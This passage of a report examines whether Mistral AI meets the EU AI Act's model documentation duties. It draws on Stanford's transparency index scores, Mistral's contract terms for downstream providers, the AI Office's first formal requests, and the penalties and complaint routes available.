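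Neither Mistral nor the AI Office is known to have said whether Large 4 is a systemic-risk model. Mistral's documentation calls it a "general-purpose multimodal model", which describes what the model does rather than its legal class.

### Stanford's index and Medium 3

Mistral was already silent about data, computation and energy before it released Large 4. In December 2025, researchers at Stanford and other universities published the latest Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers on 100 yes-or-no indicators of what they disclose about a flagship model and how they built and distribute it. Mistral scored 18 for Medium 3, the third-lowest total among 13 companies, whose average was about 41.

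Stanford CRFM gave Mistral zero on each of the first 26 indicators, which cover training data, computation and the energy used in training. Some of these indicators require little disclosure. A developer can earn the point on payments for licensed data by explaining that its contracts forbid disclosure, and the point on data workers' conditions by saying that it does not know what those conditions are.

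On web crawling, the assessors found a named Mistral program, MistralAI-User. It visits pages when someone asks Le Chat a question and, according to Mistral's documentation, does not collect training data, so the assessors gave no credit for it. On energy, they linked to an environmental study that Mistral had published in July 2025, but it covered an older model, Large 2, and Medium 3 got no credit for it.

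These zeros don't show that Mistral broke the Code, because the index measures public disclosure. A company could complete every field of the Form, give it to the AI Office and still score zero. Medium 3 also came out before the duties began, and Mistral still has time to document it.

The index is more useful as a baseline. It gave Mistral no points for Medium 3 on the type and number of chips or on who supplied the computing power. Mistral's launch post for Large 4 gives both, including who owns the data centres, and would probably earn those two points. The reference to "more than 160 languages" would not earn the point for languages, which requires a percentage for each language that makes up at least 1% of the text.

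## What the AI Office and downstream providers have received

As of early December 2026, no completed Model Documentation Form for any Mistral model has become public. Mistral offers documentation to its customers, and its documentation for Large 3 may well be equivalent to the Form. Nothing is publicly known about what Mistral has given the AI Office.

### What Mistral offers downstream providers

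Mistral has written its duty to downstream providers into its contracts. Under Mistral AI's *Additional Terms* (2025), in force since 28 November 2025, it makes documentation available to customers on an "AI Act Website". The definition of this documentation cites Article 53(1)(b), so Mistral means it to be the documentation that the Act requires. Mistral also commits to listing the products that the Act covers, stating the legal class of each, and telling customers promptly about any substantial change to the documentation.

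These promises apply only "to the extent required under Applicable AI Laws", so a customer probably could not use them to demand documentation for an exempt model such as Small 4.

The AI Act Website seems to be the AI Governance Hub, where Mistral lists its models and their classes. The zip file on Large 3's page is the best evidence that Mistral has put documentation there. But a copy of the hub's page for the Medium 3 family from 25 May 2026 shows no download, although the family includes Medium 3.5. A copy of Mistral AI's page for Leanstral from 24 August shows none either.

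Mistral may have added files since, and neither gap is necessarily a breach. Documentation for Medium 3.5 may not be due until August 2027. Mistral classes Leanstral as a "Specialized Model", which suggests that Mistral does not consider it a general-purpose model.

The only model for which Mistral AI is known to have posted documentation therefore probably doesn't need it. Devstral 2 and Large 4 do need documentation, and Mistral AI had listed both in the hub's index by 23 October. This suggests but does not prove that it has posted a file for each.

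Mistral calls the Large 3 file "Last documentation", presumably meaning the latest version. The page gives no date or version number for the file, so a customer cannot tell from the page whether Mistral has revised it since the launch.

When Mistral AI launched Large 3, it described the technical documentation as "for customers". But outsiders seem to have had little trouble getting it, since Open Future, a think tank, was quoting from it within a week.

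Anyone can also read Mistral's developer documentation and launch posts, which contain some of the same information. Mistral AI's *Mistral Medium 3.1*, a page for developers, gives the model's maximum context length and lists features such as function calling, which lets a model operate other software. Mistral AI's *Introducing Mistral Small 4* (2026) gives the intended uses and the minimum hardware, such as a single Nvidia DGX B200 system. A software company could plan much of its product from pages like these, but they contain little about training data and are a poor substitute for the documentation on it.

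The contract also has separate classes for general-purpose models, open-source general-purpose models, general-purpose models with systemic risk, and AI systems. Mistral's labels on the hub do not follow this scheme closely. Mistral labels Large 3 a general-purpose model, although the Apache 2.0 licence seems to put it in the open-source class, and "Specialized Model" is not one of the four classes. The labels are therefore too loose to show whether Mistral judged that Large 3 poses no systemic risk, or whether it documented the model because it was not claiming the open-source exemption.

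### Requests for more information

Mistral's contract repeats the Code's promise to answer customers' further questions within 14 days, but adds the condition that a request be "sufficiently precise". This is reasonable up to a point, since a request for everything about the training data would be hard to answer. It also lets Mistral argue that the 14-day period never began because a request was too vague.

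A customer that turns one of Mistral's AI systems into a high-risk system, for example by adapting a chatbot to screen job applicants, has to assess whether its product conforms to the Act. Mistral undertakes to supply reasonable further information for that assessment if the customer asks.

It is less clear where customers should send such requests. The Code requires Mistral to publish contact information for them, but the company's website has no known address specifically for documentation requests. Mistral AI's *Legal Notice*, a statement that French law requires from website publishers, gives a general email address. In *Welcome to our Legal Center*, the company invites readers to get in touch if they are unsure which terms apply to them. The contract has addresses for support and for security incidents.

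The general address may be enough, because the Code does not require a dedicated one, but a downstream provider would have to guess that it was the right place to write.

Mistral AI's *Partner-served deployment terms* (2026), in force since 28 May 2026, extend the same promises about documentation to customers who get Mistral's models through a cloud company, but make the cloud company their "sole point of contact" for requests about the product. A bank that uses a Mistral model on Microsoft's cloud is therefore told to ask Microsoft for the documentation Mistral has promised. It is unclear whether the 14 days start when Microsoft receives the request or when Mistral does.

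Mistral guarantees these customers that its products will match, in all material respects, the documentation it gives them or publishes. If the documentation is wrong, the customer may have a claim for breach of contract, which the Code does not provide. Mistral generally limits its liability to what the customer paid for the product over the previous 12 months, so the claim might be worth little to a company whose own product had failed.

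A company that downloads Large 4 without signing a contract with Mistral has none of these contractual rights. If it builds the model into its own system, it is still a downstream provider, and Mistral's duty under the Act and its commitment under the Code still cover it. It is not publicly known whether any company has formally asked Mistral for documentation, or how quickly Mistral answered.

### The AI Office's dialogues and first formal requests

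According to WSGR Data Advisor, a publication of the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the AI Office spent the year before it gained enforcement powers helping providers implement the rules, receiving information from them and holding "technical compliance dialogues". Some providers evidently gave the AI Office information before they had to. Mistral may have been one of them, but no public record shows that it was.

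The AI Office's tone changed on 24 August 2026, when it sent its first formal requests for information to providers of general-purpose models. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, published on 2 December by Mätzler, a lawyer and the founder of Prighter, a firm that represents model providers, gives the fullest account. Mätzler describes the AI Office's earlier approach as very cooperative. Mistral, which is based in France, may have had a different experience, because the Act requires only providers based outside the EU to appoint a representative.

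The AI Office called each letter a "Simple request for information". According to Mätzler, it expected providers to have already checked whether their models were general-purpose models and whether they posed systemic risk. It also expected them to have drafted the necessary documentation, and to have either signed the Code or found another way to comply with the duties in its three chapters. Providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about Article 55, which adds duties such as evaluating their models and reporting serious incidents.

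Press reports also said that more than 30 companies had been approached after they had not submitted training-data summaries or had ignored informal inquiries. The AI Accountability Lab, citing Euractiv, says that the AI Office is investigating whether providers have complied with the rule on summaries. That investigation concerns the public summary, and a company could satisfy the AI Office on that point without showing anyone a completed Form.

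No known account names Mistral as a recipient of a formal request or as one of the 30 companies, but the AI Office may still have contacted it. Euractiv asked Mistral about this in August and got no immediate reply. The AI Office sent the August requests six weeks before Large 4 reached the market, so even if Mistral received one, a reply at the time would probably not have included that model's final documentation.

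Outsiders would not normally see such an exchange. Under the Code, the AI Office receives documentation only on request, and Article 78 of the Act obliges it to protect trade secrets and other confidential business information. A journalist could apply for the documents under the EU's general rules on public access, but the Commission can refuse if disclosure would harm commercial interests or an investigation, unless there is an overriding public interest. Mistral could presumably reveal what it has supplied, since the confidentiality rules exist to protect the provider.

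### Penalties and complaints

If the AI Office found Mistral's documentation missing or wrong, it would probably talk to the company first. WSGR Data Advisor cites an FAQ in which the AI Office called compliance dialogues its preferred initial tool and said they would continue, and might intensify, after August 2026. If that did not resolve the problem, the AI Office could use its formal powers to require Mistral to correct the fault or, in serious cases, ask it to restrict or withdraw the model.

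The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of the company's annual turnover, whichever is higher, so the 3% limit applies only if turnover exceeds €500 million. The Commission can separately fine a provider for ignoring a request or answering it inaccurately, so a provider that tried to cover up neglected documentation would risk a further fine. Under Article 101 of the Act, the Commission must take into account a provider's commitments under a code of practice when it sets the amount, which could work in Mistral's favour.

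Article 89 gives downstream providers the right to complain that a model provider has infringed the Act, and Mätzler reports that the AI Office has launched a reporting channel for them, along with a complaint tool and a whistleblower tool. A complaint under Article 89 must set out the relevant facts and include the model provider's point of contact, which is another reason for Mistral to publish a clear one. The whistleblower tool could matter more for documentation that customers never see, because Mistral's own staff may be the only people who could know that a record is false until the AI Office asks for it.

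Mistral's terms bar customers from reporting a serious incident involving a Mistral product to an authority unless the law requires it. Customers must instead notify Mistral, within 48 hours if the incident involves a model that Mistral classes as posing systemic risk. Missing documentation is not a serious incident in this sense, so the clause should not prevent customers from complaining about it, though it might make them hesitate.

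### Whether private supply is enough

Mistral's silence about its dealings with the AI Office is consistent with the Code, because the Transparency chapter does not list informing the public among the documentation's purposes. The artificialintelligenceact.eu overview describes the chapter's main goal as getting information to the AI Office and downstream providers "while preserving appropriate levels of confidentiality".

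The AI Office must keep companies' documentation confidential, partly because it can ask for the reasons behind a model's key design choices, which competitors would also like to know. Confidentiality is also likely to make companies write more frankly. Mistral would have a good deal to protect. In a statement quoted by Stanford CRFM, it listed its datasets and "the training logic for models" among the assets it keeps proprietary.

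From outside, a company that had documented nothing would look much the same as one that had kept the required records, at least until the AI Office asked to see them. Liesenfeld argued in the European Open Source AI Index that nobody can test compliance without documented data. That objection was to Mistral's secrecy about training data in general, but it applies equally to a Form that only the regulator can request.

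Even the AI Office may see only part of the documentation, because it can request only the items strictly necessary for its task. If it never asks how much energy Mistral used to train Large 4, nobody outside the company may learn whether Mistral recorded the figure. The AI Office also prefers dialogue, so it could find a serious gap in Mistral's records and persuade the company to fill it without the public learning about the gap or the fix.

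The critics object mainly to the Code, since Mistral can keep the documentation private without breaking its commitment. But the public has to rely on the AI Office to check diligently that Mistral is meeting that commitment, and the Office has had formal powers for only four months.

For each model it has released since August 2025, Mistral could state on the hub whether complete documentation exists, when it was last revised, and whom to ask for more. This would reveal no secrets and would help customers, especially those building on Devstral 2 or Large 4.
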